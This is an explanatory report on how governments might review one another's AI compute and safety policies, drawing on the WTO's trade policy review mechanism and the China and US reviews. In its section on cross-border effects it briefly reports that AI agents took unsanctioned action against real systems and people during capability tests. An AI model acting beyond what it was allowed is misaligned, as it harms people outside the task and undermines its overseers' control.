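# International review of national AI compute and safety policies

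## What is an international review of national AI policy?

Governments have begun to write rules about who may buy the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI), which tests AI developers must run, and what companies must report after an accident. An international review of national AI policy is an arrangement in which governments examine one another's AI rules on a regular schedule and by a common procedure. The usual model comes from trade. Under the Trade Policy Review Mechanism (TPRM), members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) periodically examine every member's trade policies. No review of AI policy has comparable reach, although several international bodies already examine parts of national AI policy.

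### Peer review and its neighbours

An international review of national AI policy is a form of peer review (unrelated to the refereeing of scientific papers). *Peer Review and the Global Anti-Corruption Conventions*, by Bao and Hall, uses a definition from Fabrizio Pagani, who wrote in 2002 about the working method of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries: the "systematic examination and assessment of the performance of a state by other states". Its purpose is to help the reviewed state make better policy, adopt practices that have worked elsewhere and keep to agreed standards. It is non-adversarial, and it depends on states trusting one another and the process.

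The steps are much the same across fields. The state under review answers a questionnaire or writes a report about itself. Experts or officials from other states study what it submits, with help from a secretariat (the permanent staff of an international body), and the state comments on a draft country report. The members then meet, and the state presents its case and takes questions from other governments. UNCSD Secretariat's *Lessons from the Peer Review Mechanism* (2011), a brief for a United Nations conference on sustainable development, compares a dozen such arrangements, which differ widely. Any UN member may question a country under review by the Human Rights Council. Under the UN Convention against Corruption, two states chosen by lot conduct the review, and only a summary of their report must be published.

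The same brief states that peer review enforces nothing and does not replace courts or systems that verify facts. People discussing AI can easily confuse these processes. Suppose a state has told other governments that any developer who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power must test it for dangerous capabilities before release. Five different procedures could apply to that law.

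| Procedure | What comes under examination | What the examiners would ask about the testing law | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The state's policy | Why this threshold? Who runs the tests, what follows a bad result, and how has the law worked so far? | A report, questions from other states, often recommendations |
| Verification | The facts that the state has declared | Do the state's records include every training run above the threshold, and did the tests take place? | A finding on whether the declaration is true |
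| Dispute settlement | The state's conduct, after another state complains | Did the state break a treaty obligation when it let a model go untested? | A ruling, sometimes with a remedy |
| Certification of a state | The state's oversight, against an agreed standard | Does the law, as officials apply it, meet the standard? | A pass or a fail |
| Company audit | One developer and its models | Did this company test this model properly? | An auditor's opinion on the company |

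Verification means checking that a state's declarations are true, using inspection, technical means or independent data. Inspectors might, for example, compare declared training runs with the electricity that data centres used. Peer reviewers can do a little of this, but only as much as the reviewed states will accept. Bao and Hall recount that when governments negotiated the review under the anti-corruption convention, one group opposed site visits, published reports and any role for civil society, while another thought all three were necessary for gathering information. They reached a compromise in Doha in 2009. States therefore bargain beforehand over how good the facts in a peer review will be.

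Company audits also matter to peer review because without them a government may have little first-hand knowledge to bring to a hearing. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the work of a 40-member body that the General Assembly established in 2025, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Foreign officials who reviewed the testing law could then be reading a government's account of what companies had told it. Audit rules differ even within one country. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws on advanced AI from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, shows that California only asks developers to disclose whether they used an outside auditor, while an Illinois bill that had won approval by June 2026 makes outside audits compulsory.

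### Compute, and why governments regulate through it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. It can be measured in chips, electrical power or operations. An operation (FLOP, for floating-point operation) is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. It is a total number of operations, however long they took, whereas a machine's capacity is a speed, in operations per second. People easily confuse the two because both are abbreviated as "FLOPs".

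*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025. It had 200,000 AI chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion, and it needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. At its theoretical top speed of 2 × 10^20 operations per second, it could perform 10^25 operations in about 14 hours and 10^26 in just under six days. Each figure is a legal threshold in at least one jurisdiction. Real training runs take longer because they reach only part of the theoretical speed.

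Much of compute's appeal to regulators comes from its scale. A site that needs as much power as a city is hard to hide. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, whereas nobody can be sure what the finished model will do until someone tests it. The hardware also comes from very few companies. The United Nations panel lists steps in the supply chain where a single firm holds at least 80% of the world market: ASML in Europe for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in East Asia for leading-edge manufacturing, and NVIDIA in the United States for chip design. A government with authority over one of these firms can affect developers far outside its territory.

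Compute is only a proxy for danger. Two models trained with the same compute may differ widely in what they can do, and a small model may be risky. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute used to train notable models. At that rate, training runs would reach a threshold ten times above today's largest run in under two years.

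### What the policies look like in 2026

Compute policy is a government's rules and spending on AI chips, data centres and large training runs. Safety policy is its rules and institutions for preventing serious harm from AI, such as testing, incident reporting and powers to stop a release. The testing law in the example belongs to both because it uses compute to determine who it covers and imposes a safety duty on them.

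Export controls are probably the most far-reaching compute policy. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the US government has revised the limits several times. In June 2026 it also used export control powers on models. CSIS reports that a directive of 12 June blocked access by non-US citizens to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic. Other compute policy consists of spending, such as India's ongoing purchases of computing hardware under its IndiaAI Mission.

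The European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Regulators may also designate smaller models individually, which partly answers the objection that compute is a crude measure. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission can start fining developers who breach them.

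The United States has no comparable federal law. California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times Europe's. The largest developers above that threshold must publish a safety framework describing the severe risks they foresee and how they plan to contain them, and must report critical safety incidents.

China's rules depend on whether a service is offered to the public, not on compute. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that could sway opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Reviewers would therefore learn very little by asking China about compute thresholds. They would do better to ask when a developer has to show its model to the state and what officials do next.

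*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the legal texts of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the government bodies set up to test models has the power to act on the results. The working paper also reports that France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, but published estimates put both companies' compute below 10^26 operations. A country could therefore adopt California's threshold of 10^26 operations and describe its law truthfully to peer countries, even if the law applied to none of its own companies. Competent questioning would reveal this gap, which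 a checklist would miss.

### Why one state's policy concerns another

Trade policy clearly affects other countries, since a tariff in one costs exporters in another. Some compute policy works the same way. When Washington refuses a licence, it determines what a data centre abroad can install, and the United Nations panel writes of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support".

Safety policy has a less direct effect, through the models themselves. In an example from Schwab and colleagues, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on the developer's choice of training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear in any country the model reaches. Most governments have to deal with models from companies they can neither license nor tax. Even testing can affect people and systems outside the test. In July 2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and two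 developers reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so in practice they depend on the rules of the states where the developers are based.

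Another worry is that strict rules will send developers to places with laxer ones. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts that the EU warned against a race to the bottom at the UN's dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. Such a race could start because cloud services let a developer use machines in another country, and so move a training run abroad without relocating any engineers.

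It is doubtful that many developers would move abroad, because the AI Act covers models on the European market wherever they were trained, so moving does not help a developer that wants European customers. Schwab and colleagues also relay an argument from Christoph (2026) that a developer can offer the same model everywhere but supply full documentation only where the law requires it. If so, states with weak rules would usually get the same model but know less about it. Iradukunda (2025), whom they cite on the other side, points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Because customising a model for each market is expensive, Europe's requirements may become the baseline elsewhere. Both arguments are predictions about firms' costs, and the race to the bottom remains more a plausible fear than a documented trend.

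Rivalry can also discourage safety rules, because a government that makes its own developers stop and test may hand the lead to another country's developers. CSIS describes US policy since 2025 in roughly these terms, as an effort to remove burdensome regulation so that the country prevails over China in particular. If governments avoid safety rules because they doubt that others have any, credible information about those others could change their minds, and this seems the best argument for regular review. Such information will not persuade a government that wants the lead whatever its rivals do. Even a government open to persuasion may suspect a rival of cheating and want verification, which requires much more than a report with a hearing.

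### Where the compute is

How much a state's policy matters to others depends heavily on how much compute it governs. According to the UN panel's report, released on 1 July (United Nations, 2026), 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known public and private clusters was in the United States in 2025, 15% was in China and 10% was in the rest of the world. A cluster is a large set of chips that work together as one machine.

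The Indian Express reported the figure less precisely than the panel did, giving 75% as the American share of "global AI computing capacity", though it quoted the panel's exact sentence further down. The panel took the numbers from Pilz and colleagues, who added up the theoretical speed of the machines they could find in each country. They counted only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time, and they worked from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. Their data cover an estimated 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity. One known gap is Google, which says little about where it deploys its own chips.

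The researchers believe that the national shares are broadly representative, even though the sample misses at least four-fifths of the total. That is easy to accept for an American lead of this size, but it is harder to tell whether China's true share is 15% or 25%. The data also stop in March 2025, when the performance of the leading systems was doubling every nine months, so it may well have doubled twice since.

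A machine's location does not show who uses it, because customers in other countries rent many of these systems. It also does not mean that the local government controls the compute. Companies held about 80% of the capacity in the dataset, so a state preparing for review would have to get most of its facts from them.

The United Nations panel reports 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else. China's share of these models is about a third, more than double its share of known compute. By either measure, the two countries together account for roughly nine-tenths of the total, so a review that both declined to join would cover only the rules for the rest.

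## How does the World Trade Organization review its members' trade policies?

Every WTO member, including the United States and China, has agreed to let other governments examine its trade policies at regular intervals. Countries must accept these reviews to join, because the Trade Policy Review Mechanism (TPRM) is part of the treaty that founded the organization. Its legal text is Annex 3 of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, signed in 1994. The annex is only three pages long (Grammling, 2009, *WTO's Trade Policy Review Mechanism*) and leaves much of the practical detail to later decisions by the members.

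### Origin and aims

Governments began these reviews before the WTO existed. The reviews came out of the Uruguay Round, the talks that eventually created the WTO, held under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1940s treaty on trade in goods. According to a WTO account that the campaign group KEI reproduces, ministers met in Montreal in December 1988, halfway through the round, and set up the review mechanism provisionally before the rest of the round was agreed. Reviews started in 1989 and at first covered only goods. They became permanent when the WTO opened in 1995, and expanded to cover services and intellectual property.

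Annex 3 sets out three aims for reviews. They should make every member's trade policies more transparent and easier to understand. This should lead members to keep more closely to the rules and their own commitments, which should in turn help the trading system run more smoothly. A review can achieve only the first aim directly. The other two depend on whether governments change their behavior when others can see what they do, which is an empirical question.

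The annex does not limit which "trade policies and practices" members may discuss. According to METI's *Monitoring Trade Policies/Measures*, a 2019 chapter by Japan's trade ministry, reviews regularly cover investment, energy, taxation and competition policy. Members can also question a measure that breaks no WTO rule if it seems to make poor economic sense. Grammling recounts that members discussed exchange rates and income inequality at China's 2008 review. In 2018, according to KEI's list of cases, Malaysia explained why it had licensed a hepatitis C drug without the patent holder's consent.

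### The clause against enforcement

Under the first paragraph of Annex 3, the mechanism may not serve as "a basis for the enforcement of specific obligations" or for dispute settlement, and it may not impose new policy commitments. METI explains that a government bringing a dispute therefore cannot use the content of a review as a finding of fact, and that other members' comments at the hearing do not oblige the reviewed state to change a measure.

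The annex gives no reasons for the clause, but the rest of the design suggests some. The reviewed state has to answer written questions about its own measures, and the WTO publishes the answers. If a trading rival could use those answers before a dispute panel, the state's lawyers would probably draft them all, and the other members would learn very little from the hearing. The reviews are also broad, and a government that accepts questions about its tax system or energy subsidies would take a considerable risk if the discussion could create obligations it had never negotiated. The WTO also has a separate procedure for enforcement, in which the accused state can defend itself under rules of evidence and argument that a review hearing lacks.

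The protection is narrower than it may look, because a government can learn about a measure during a review and then collect its own evidence. METI recommends that members gather information broadly at the review, discuss any suspect measure in one of the WTO's specialised committees, and start a dispute if they still think it illegal. It sees the greatest benefit for countries with few resources to monitor other countries' laws.

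### One review from start to finish

The Trade Policy Review Body, which consists of all WTO members, conducts the reviews. According to the WTO's *The Trade Policy Review Body (TPRB)*, the General Council acts as this body when it meets to review trade policies, under a chairperson whom the body elects each year. The body adopts each year's review programme by the middle of the previous year, so a government has at least six months' notice.

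The WTO's secretariat writes a factual report on the state under review. According to the WTO's 2026 training slides, staff first write to the government to request information. They draft the report from the reply, published material and what the state has already reported to the WTO, then send the draft to the capital for written comments. They then travel there to discuss the draft with officials and finish it. The report has chapters on the economy, the framework for trade and investment policy, individual measures such as tariffs, and selected sectors.

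Annex 3, which also circulates separately as the WTO's *Trade Policy Review Mechanism*, requires the secretariat to write this report "on its own responsibility" and to seek clarification from the member concerned. The member can therefore correct errors and argue over wording, but it has no veto. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the secretariat gives way in these talks, because the annex requires the WTO to publish the finished report but not the draft or the member's comments on it.

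The reviewed state also submits its own report. Under the legal text, this is a "full report" that describes its policies in an agreed format, but according to the WTO's slides, it should be a forward-looking policy statement of 10–15 pages that avoids repeating the secretariat's report. In practice, then, the main work of describing policies has moved from the state to the secretariat. This relieves governments with small trade ministries, and it means that the reviewed state does not write the longest document in the review.

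**Questions and answers.** Any member may send written questions in advance. The reviewed state can choose between two timetables:

| | Ordinary timetable | Longer timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Members receive both reports | 5 weeks before the meeting | 8 weeks before |
| Members send their questions | 2 weeks before | 5 weeks before |
| The state sends its answers to the secretariat | 1 day before | 5 working days before |
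| Members receive the answers | On the day of the meeting | 4 working days before |

On either timetable, members have three weeks to read the reports and write their questions. The state under review chooses the timetable, and only the longer one gives members time to study the answers before they speak. But the longer timetable also makes the reports less current. Both go to the translators five weeks before members receive them, so the text is thirteen weeks old at the hearing instead of ten.

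The review meeting takes two days, usually with a free day between them. India's, for example, took place on 21 and 23 July 2026. On the first day, the chair opens the meeting, the head of the reviewed state's delegation makes a statement, and a discussant introduces the debate before other members speak. The discussant comes from another member's delegation but speaks in a personal capacity. Under Annex 3, the chair chooses the discussant in consultation with the reviewed state, which gives that state some influence over who frames the discussion.

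On the second day the head of delegation summarises the state's responses, the discussant and the members speak again, and the chair makes concluding remarks. These remarks mostly relay what members said. After the review of the United States in December 2022, the chair reported that most members saw the deadlock over the WTO's appeals court as a danger to the organization's judicial function and hoped that the United States would lead the reform, according to *WTO* (Kanth, 2026), a news article on the next American review. The remarks did not require the United States to do anything.

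**Publication and follow-up.** The secretariat and government reports go online at 2 p.m. on the first day of the meeting. The state has a month after the meeting to answer outstanding questions. The questions, answers and minutes appear about six weeks after the meeting, so outsiders can read nearly everything. Civil society groups could not attend the meetings as of 2009, when Grammling argued for letting them in. On request, the secretariat holds a follow-up event in the country's capital to discuss the results and identify where the country needs technical help.

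The legal procedure ends when the WTO's Ministerial Conference, its highest body, takes note of the documents. The members do not vote on the report or adopt recommendations, and the reviewed state has no duty to say what it will do next. Control over the texts looks like this:

| Text | Who controls it | What the reviewed state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat report | WTO secretariat | Comment on the draft in writing and in person, without a veto |
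| Government report | The reviewed state | Write what it likes |
| Written questions | The members that ask them | Answer them |
| Answers | The reviewed state | Decide how much to disclose |
| Discussant's remarks | The discussant | Be consulted on the choice of discussant |
| Concluding remarks | The chair | Nothing in Annex 3 gives it a right to amend them |

### How often each member comes up

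How often a member is reviewed depends on its impact on the trading system, which Annex 3 measures by the member's share of world trade. Under the 1994 text, the four largest traders, counting the European Union as one, were reviewed every two years, the next sixteen every four years and everyone else every six years. Members may allow a longer interval for least-developed countries, the poorest group in the United Nations' classification.

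Ranking members by trade volume means they don't have to negotiate over who belongs at the top. METI named the EU, the United States, China and Japan as the top four in 2019. By 2026 the WTO listed the United Kingdom in Japan's place. The rule considers only trade volume, and METI complains that it leaves too long a gap between reviews for countries such as Brazil and India, whose policies change often. The annex has one provision for such cases. If a member changes its policies in a way that may seriously affect its trading partners, the review body can, after consultation, ask it to bring its next review forward.

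On 26 July 2017, the General Council agreed by consensus to add one year to each review cycle, so the intervals have been three, five and seven years since 1 January 2019. More countries had joined since 1995, and *Council Decision establishing the position to be taken* (Council of the European Union, 2017) explains that the growing number of reviews had become a burden on members and the secretariat. *General Council elects Vice-Chairs for MC11, amends TPR mechanism* (Raja, 2017) reports that this was the first amendment to the mechanism since its creation.

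Members revised the meeting rules at about the same time. A member on the longer timetable now has a fourth week to prepare its answers and can ask for panels on the second day instead of prepared speeches. Any member may present a major policy change to the review body between reviews.

### The workload

The WTO has 166 members. The EU and its 27 member states hold 28 of those memberships but undergo a single review, which leaves 139 units to examine. Applying the old and the new cycles to this membership shows what the amendment saved:

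| Group | Units | Reviews a year on the old cycle | Reviews a year on the new cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest traders | 4 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2.0 | 4 ÷ 3 = 1.3 |
| Next sixteen | 16 | 16 ÷ 4 = 4.0 | 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2 |
| All others | 119 | 119 ÷ 6 = 19.8 | 119 ÷ 7 = 17.0 |
| Total | 139 | 25.8 | 21.5 |

The new rule requires 21 or 22 reviews a year, about four fewer than the old one. Nearly four-fifths of these are of the 119 smaller traders, although each is reviewed only once in seven years. Annual reviews of the four largest would add fewer than three to the yearly total. Most of the effort in a universal system goes to members that matter little to world trade, even when the rules require more frequent reviews of the largest.

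These figures are upper estimates, because least-developed countries may wait longer between reviews and some members share a review. The historical average is still close to them. METI counts 485 reviews between 1995 and the end of 2018, or about 20 a year, and Raja reports 18 to 24 a year before the amendment.

The WTO appears to have held fewer reviews recently. The catalogue of published reports in its *Trade Policy Reviews* lists eight hearings from September to December 2025 and seven from February to July 2026, a total of fifteen in the twelve months to July 2026. That is about 70% of what the rule requires, though the true number may be somewhat higher because a catalogue of publications can omit reviews or list them late. A shortage of money may be part of the explanation. The WTO reported a "serious liquidity crisis" in 2025 that affected most of its operations, but it is not clear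 that the crisis prevented any reviews.

The United States is a clear case of delay. Its last review took place in December 2022, so the next was due in December 2025. According to Kanth, the hearing will take place on 16–18 December 2026, a year late. He assumes that the old two-year cycle still applies, so he dates the delay from 2024 and suggests that the change of administration after the American election may have caused it. That would explain a missed date in late 2024 better than one in December 2025. Annex 3 contains no penalty for a late review and no procedure for holding one without the state's cooperation.

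### What happens between reviews

If hearings were the only source of information, little would be known about most members for years. Two other procedures supply much of the missing information, one relying on the member states and the other on the secretariat.

The first is notification, a state's duty to tell the other members about a new or changed measure. Annex 3 calls for a brief report whenever a member's trade policy changes significantly, and for an annual update of statistics. Most notification duties come from other WTO agreements, and their timing varies by subject. Members must report any anti-dumping actions (extra duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices) every six months and their subsidies every two years. They must report a safeguard, an emergency restriction on imports, as soon as they open an investigation or impose the measure.

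Under the anti-dumping rules, a member that took no action during a six-month reporting period must still file a "nil" notification, so that others can tell whether it had nothing to report or failed to report. Members without an authority to investigate dumping can file a one-time notice instead, which holds until they create one. According to the WTO's *Overview of Developments in the International Trading Environment* (2025), 62 members reported for the second half of 2024, 50 were covered by the one-time notice, and 27 sent nothing. The WTO thinks that few of those 27 had taken any action, because none had ever notified it of an investigating authority.

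Other gaps in members' reporting are harder to excuse. Members had still not submitted 2,114 (23%) of the roughly 9,400 regular agriculture notifications due for 1995–2023. For 1995, 51% of members notified subsidies and another 26% reported that they had none to notify. For 2023, those shares were 42% and 7%, so about half the members had filed nothing. Some may still file, but until they do, the secretariat has to find the information in other ways when it prepares their reviews.

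Other governments can also question the measures they learn about from notifications. WTO committees meet two or three times a year, and members can raise the same measure at every meeting until they are satisfied. The committee on agriculture alone received 834 questions in the year to mid-October 2025. These exchanges are narrower than a policy review and mostly concern whether a measure complies with a particular agreement, but they happen much sooner.

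The second procedure is trade monitoring, in which the secretariat compiles new measures from all members into one report. It began with the financial crisis of 2008, when governments feared protectionism. The WTO's Director-General set up a working group that October, and the secretariat sent members a first, unpublished report in January 2009. The secretariat relied on a paragraph of Annex 3 that provided for an annual overview of the trading environment, so members did not have to amend the treaty. In 2011 ministers asked for the monitoring to be continued and strengthened. The WTO now circulates two monitoring reports a year, down from four. One covers all members, and the other, which the WTO prepares with the OECD and the UN's trade and development body, covers the G20 group of large economies.

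For each report, the secretariat asks members for their new measures and searches government websites, notifications and independent databases for others. It then shows each member the entries about its own policies, which the member can correct before publication. The WTO calls this step "verification", although the member checks the secretariat's account rather than being inspected itself. According to METI, the secretariat can still print an entry that a government has not confirmed, with a note saying so. In 2025 only 71 of the 166 members replied to the secretariat's requests. These 71 accounted for about 75% of world imports, so the members that did not reply were mainly small traders.

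Monitoring is much faster than the review cycle. According to the WTO's November 2025 report, new import measures covered $2,640 billion of trade in twelve months, or 11.1% of world imports, up from $611 billion a year earlier. These figures exclude trade remedies, such as anti-dumping duties, and measures that ease trade. Most of the increase came from developments since early 2025, and members could read about it before the year ended. The report lists the new measures under "other trade and trade-related measures" and does not call any of them protectionist or illegal. The WTO keeps this category neutral because some of the measures restrict trade, while the effect of others depends on how governments apply them.

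## What has trade policy review achieved?

Trade policy review has done best on transparency, one of its three aims. The WTO has examined nearly all its members, many of them several times, and publishes the questions and answers. There is far less evidence that the reviews have achieved the other two aims, closer adherence to the rules and a smoother trading system. The latest reviews of China and the United States show that a large government can take full part in a review and still withhold the information other members most want, or keep a policy that most of them object to.

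### Coverage

Between 1989 and the end of 2016 the review body held 452 reviews, which reached 153 of the 164 members the organization then had, according to the WTO. Only 7% of members had never had one. At 15 to 20 reviews a year since then, the total by mid-2026 would be roughly 600 to 640. (METI's count of 485 by the end of 2018 probably starts in 1989 as well, although METI dates it from 1995.)

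Members are not always reviewed on time. In a conference paper, *Peer-reviewing in international institutions*, Karlas and Parízek (2017) examined 2009 to 2014, one full cycle under the old six-year rule. They found that 14 of 133 members, counting the EU as one, were not reviewed in that period. Some of these may have been least-developed countries, which the rules allow to wait longer.

Between reviews, transparency depends on notifications. WTO agreements contain about 170 notification duties, and the usual measure of compliance is the number of notifications members have filed divided by the number due. Agriculture, where 23% of notifications were missing in 2025, scores 77%. This rate counts a notification filed ten years late the same as one filed on time, and the older filings hide any recent decline, such as the apparent fall in reporting of farm subsidies.

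A compliance rate also counts every member equally, so a missing form from a country that subsidises almost nothing lowers the rate as much as a missing form from one of the largest subsidisers. The rate does not measure whether the submitted forms were complete, which was the main dispute in China's review.

### Who asks the questions

Karlas and Parízek built a dataset of 2,870 oral statements and 1,836 sets of written questions from the published records of all 94 reviews held in those six years. They calculated each member's percentage share of four totals (the number and length of written questions, and the number and length of oral statements) and averaged the four shares into an index of activity. If all 133 members had been equally active, each would have scored 0.75.

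| Member | Share of written text (%) | Share of oral statements (%) | Activity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 13.9 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| United States | 11.0 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Canada | 7.6 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| China | 8.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Brazil | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Nigeria | 0.03 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The first six members account for almost half the text of the written exchanges (the researchers counted questions and answers together) but less than a quarter of the oral statements. Nigeria, the only African country among the 25 most active, took part almost entirely by speaking. The researchers' explanation is that a speech takes a delegation little effort, while a useful written question requires studying the other country's laws. This matters because the written questions oblige a government to put details on the record.

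Attention is just as uneven among the members under review. On average, a member received written questions from 16 others and statements from 33. More than 70 members spoke at the reviews of the largest traders, while some of the smallest countries received questions from only four or five.

Developing countries use the reviews, though not all of them do. Colombia, Ecuador and Costa Rica were among the 25 most active members, and 80% of the membership took part directly at least once. Another 18 members took part only through a group that spoke for them, and nine did not take part at all. Participation may have grown, since the researchers contrast their result with an earlier one. *Developing countries in the WTO Trade Policy Review Mechanism* (Ghosh, 2010) found that participation was rare even among fairly large members between 1995 and 2007. Ghosh also saw a problem with the reports,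 and wanted the WTO to produce the specific information that developing countries need and to help them build their own capacity to monitor others, partly from unofficial sources.

Karlas and Parízek ran regressions on just over a hundred members to explain the differences in their activity. The size of a country's economy was by far the best predictor. A one-standard-deviation difference in economic size was associated with a difference of 0.67 standard deviations in activity, compared with 0.27 for the number of international organizations a country belongs to and 0.16 for how democratic it is. Together with exposure to trade, these factors accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. The size of a country's diplomatic mission in Geneva made no detectable difference after controlling for economic size, but the two are hard to separate because large economies tend to have large missions.

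An AI review would probably rely on even fewer governments to ask questions, because most lack staff who understand how developers test advanced models. Open membership would give every state the right to ask, but perhaps half a dozen would still ask most of the probing questions.

### Whether reviews change policy

None of these figures shows that a government changed a measure because of its review. Karlas and Parízek (2019), in *The Process Performance of the WTO Trade Policy Review Mechanism*, extended the work to the WTO's first twenty years, but they again assessed the process, looking at how many members took part, how much of world trade the participants covered and what they contributed. There is much less research on effects. In their 2017 paper, they describe most earlier work on the mechanism as either legal analysis of its design or general description.

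The effect of these reviews is hard to measure, mainly because the WTO reviews everyone. A researcher would want to compare reviewed members with similar members that had no review, but hardly any exist. Members that miss their turn are a poor substitute, because a government that puts off its review may well have something to hide or a disorganized ministry. Comparing members with frequent and infrequent reviews does not work either. The rules assign the most frequent reviews to the largest traders, which differ from the rest in almost every way that affects trade policy.

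Because trade volume largely determines when a review falls due, a researcher could look for the effect of reviews by checking whether members repeal measures or file overdue notifications unusually often in the months around their hearings. This method would miss any measure that a ministry never adopted because it expected awkward questions.

China's subsidy notification shows how hard it is to tell whether a review caused a particular action. China filed the notification in 2023, a year before its review, and its delegation cited it at the hearing. The approaching review may have encouraged the ministry to finish it, but another WTO agreement already requires such a notification every two years, so China might have filed it anyway.

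Opinions on the mechanism's value differ partly because people expect different things from it. Grammling judged in 2009 that transparency had "increased significantly" and that preparing for a review helps countries whose ministries lack trade analysts. Valentin Zahrnt called the reports superficial and uncritical in *The WTO's Trade Policy Review Mechanism*, a paper prompted by fears of protectionism during the financial crisis. He argued that the reports should aim at domestic politics, by helping people in the reviewed country compare its policies with those of other countries and by showing what protection costs the economy as a whole.

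Zahrnt's proposal plausibly assumes that a government has little reason to drop a tariff because a foreign ambassador dislikes it, but may listen to its own manufacturers once they learn what the tariff costs them. The WTO has made only limited use of such groups. Grammling reports that the international trade union confederation asked for a section on labour standards in the reviews and did not get one, so it wrote parallel reports on the same countries. However, the charge that the reviews are uncritical does not fit the secretariat's 2024 report on China well.

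### China's review of July 2024

China's ninth review took place on 17 and 19 July 2024. Members sent more than 1,500 written questions, and 72 members spoke, according to the WTO's *Concluding remarks by the Chairperson*. The average review between 2009 and 2014 drew about 380 questions, judging by yearly totals from Karlas and Parízek.

The secretariat's 173-page report was unusually blunt. In *China's industrial support programmes lack transparency, WTO says*, a Reuters article from the first day, Farge quotes its complaint of an "overall lack of transparency" about government support for industry. The secretariat could not establish the size of government funds that it said used public resources to buy stakes in companies in key industries. It also found that China's subsidy notifications gave no spending levels for several sectors where support was likely to affect the rest of the world.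 The Irish Examiner's *WTO cites a 'lack of transparency' on China's industrial subsidies* quotes this passage, which names electric vehicles, steel, aluminium, solar modules, glass, shipbuilding and semiconductors. The missing figures for semiconductors would cover part of compute policy in an AI review.

The secretariat also wrote that China's shift from industry towards services "came to a halt", as Bermingham and Delaney reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

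Western governments took up the point about subsidies. In *EU Statement at the 9th Trade Policy Review*, Aguiar Machado (2024) reminded China that transparency was a main purpose of the mechanism and called the gaps in its information on industrial and farm subsidies "troubling". He also praised China's part in talks on reforming dispute settlement. The American statement was much harsher. In *Trade Policy Review of the People's Republic of China*, Bisbee accused China of running a "predatory" non-market economy and aiming to dominate whole industries. He said China had shown no interest in fundamental change, which suggests that the United States did not expect the review to alter much.

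Many developing countries, by contrast, praised China as a market for their raw materials and for its cooperation with poorer countries, according to Kanth. A government under review can therefore usually find support in the record for its own account of the meeting.

China disputed both the facts and the definitions. Han Yong, a member of its delegation, told the second session that the 2023 notification covered manufacturing, agriculture and fisheries and went down to county level (China's Permanent Mission to the WTO, 2024). He said the information had been very difficult to collect because China has so many layers of local government. He insisted that the investment funds all operated on market terms, so there were "no subsidies at all". He also objected to longer export control lists elsewhere and asked those present to remember who had paralysed the WTO's appeals court.

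Much of what China said is compatible with what the secretariat said. A notification can list programmes in every county and still omit how much the government spends on steel or chips. The disagreement over the funds is harder to settle, because an outsider cannot tell whether a fund subsidises a company without knowing the terms on which it invested, and those terms remain undisclosed. The secretariat has no power to obtain them, so it could only record that it did not have them.

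In his closing remarks, the chair commended China for answering within the deadline but reported that "considerable scepticism" remained about its subsidy notifications. China had thus met its procedural duties without resolving the main concern. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The WTO Review of China's Trade Policy* compares the secretariat's report with China's own. The secretariat pointed to a growing number of state-owned firms in key industries, for instance, while China described measures to reform them. A review based only on the government's report would have given readers much less to compare.

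The follow-up was modest. The programme of the WTO's *TPR Follow-up Workshop* (2025) shows that WTO staff went to Beijing for three days in September 2025, fourteen months after the hearing. One session covered the subsidies identified in the review and the members' responses, and another covered how to design industrial policies that comply with WTO rules. Such training may improve later notifications, but it cannot make a ministry release figures that its government wants to keep private.

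Two years after the review, the argument had hardly changed. In June 2026, an OECD report found that global industrial subsidies were at their highest since the financial crisis, largely because of China. China rejected the report, but a vice commerce minister said the country supported talks on limiting distorting subsidies and making policies more transparent, according to The Standard's *China backs talks on fair competition subsidies vice commerce minister says*.

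### The United States in 2022, and the missed review

The last completed review of the United States, its fifteenth, took place on 14 and 16 December 2022. More than 60 members commented, according to the American ambassador in *Remarks by Ambassador Pagan at the WTO Trade Policy Review Group*, published by AJOT. China Daily reported that China alone sent 312 written questions, and that it objected to American subsidies, export controls and tariffs imposed under a domestic law known as Section 301.

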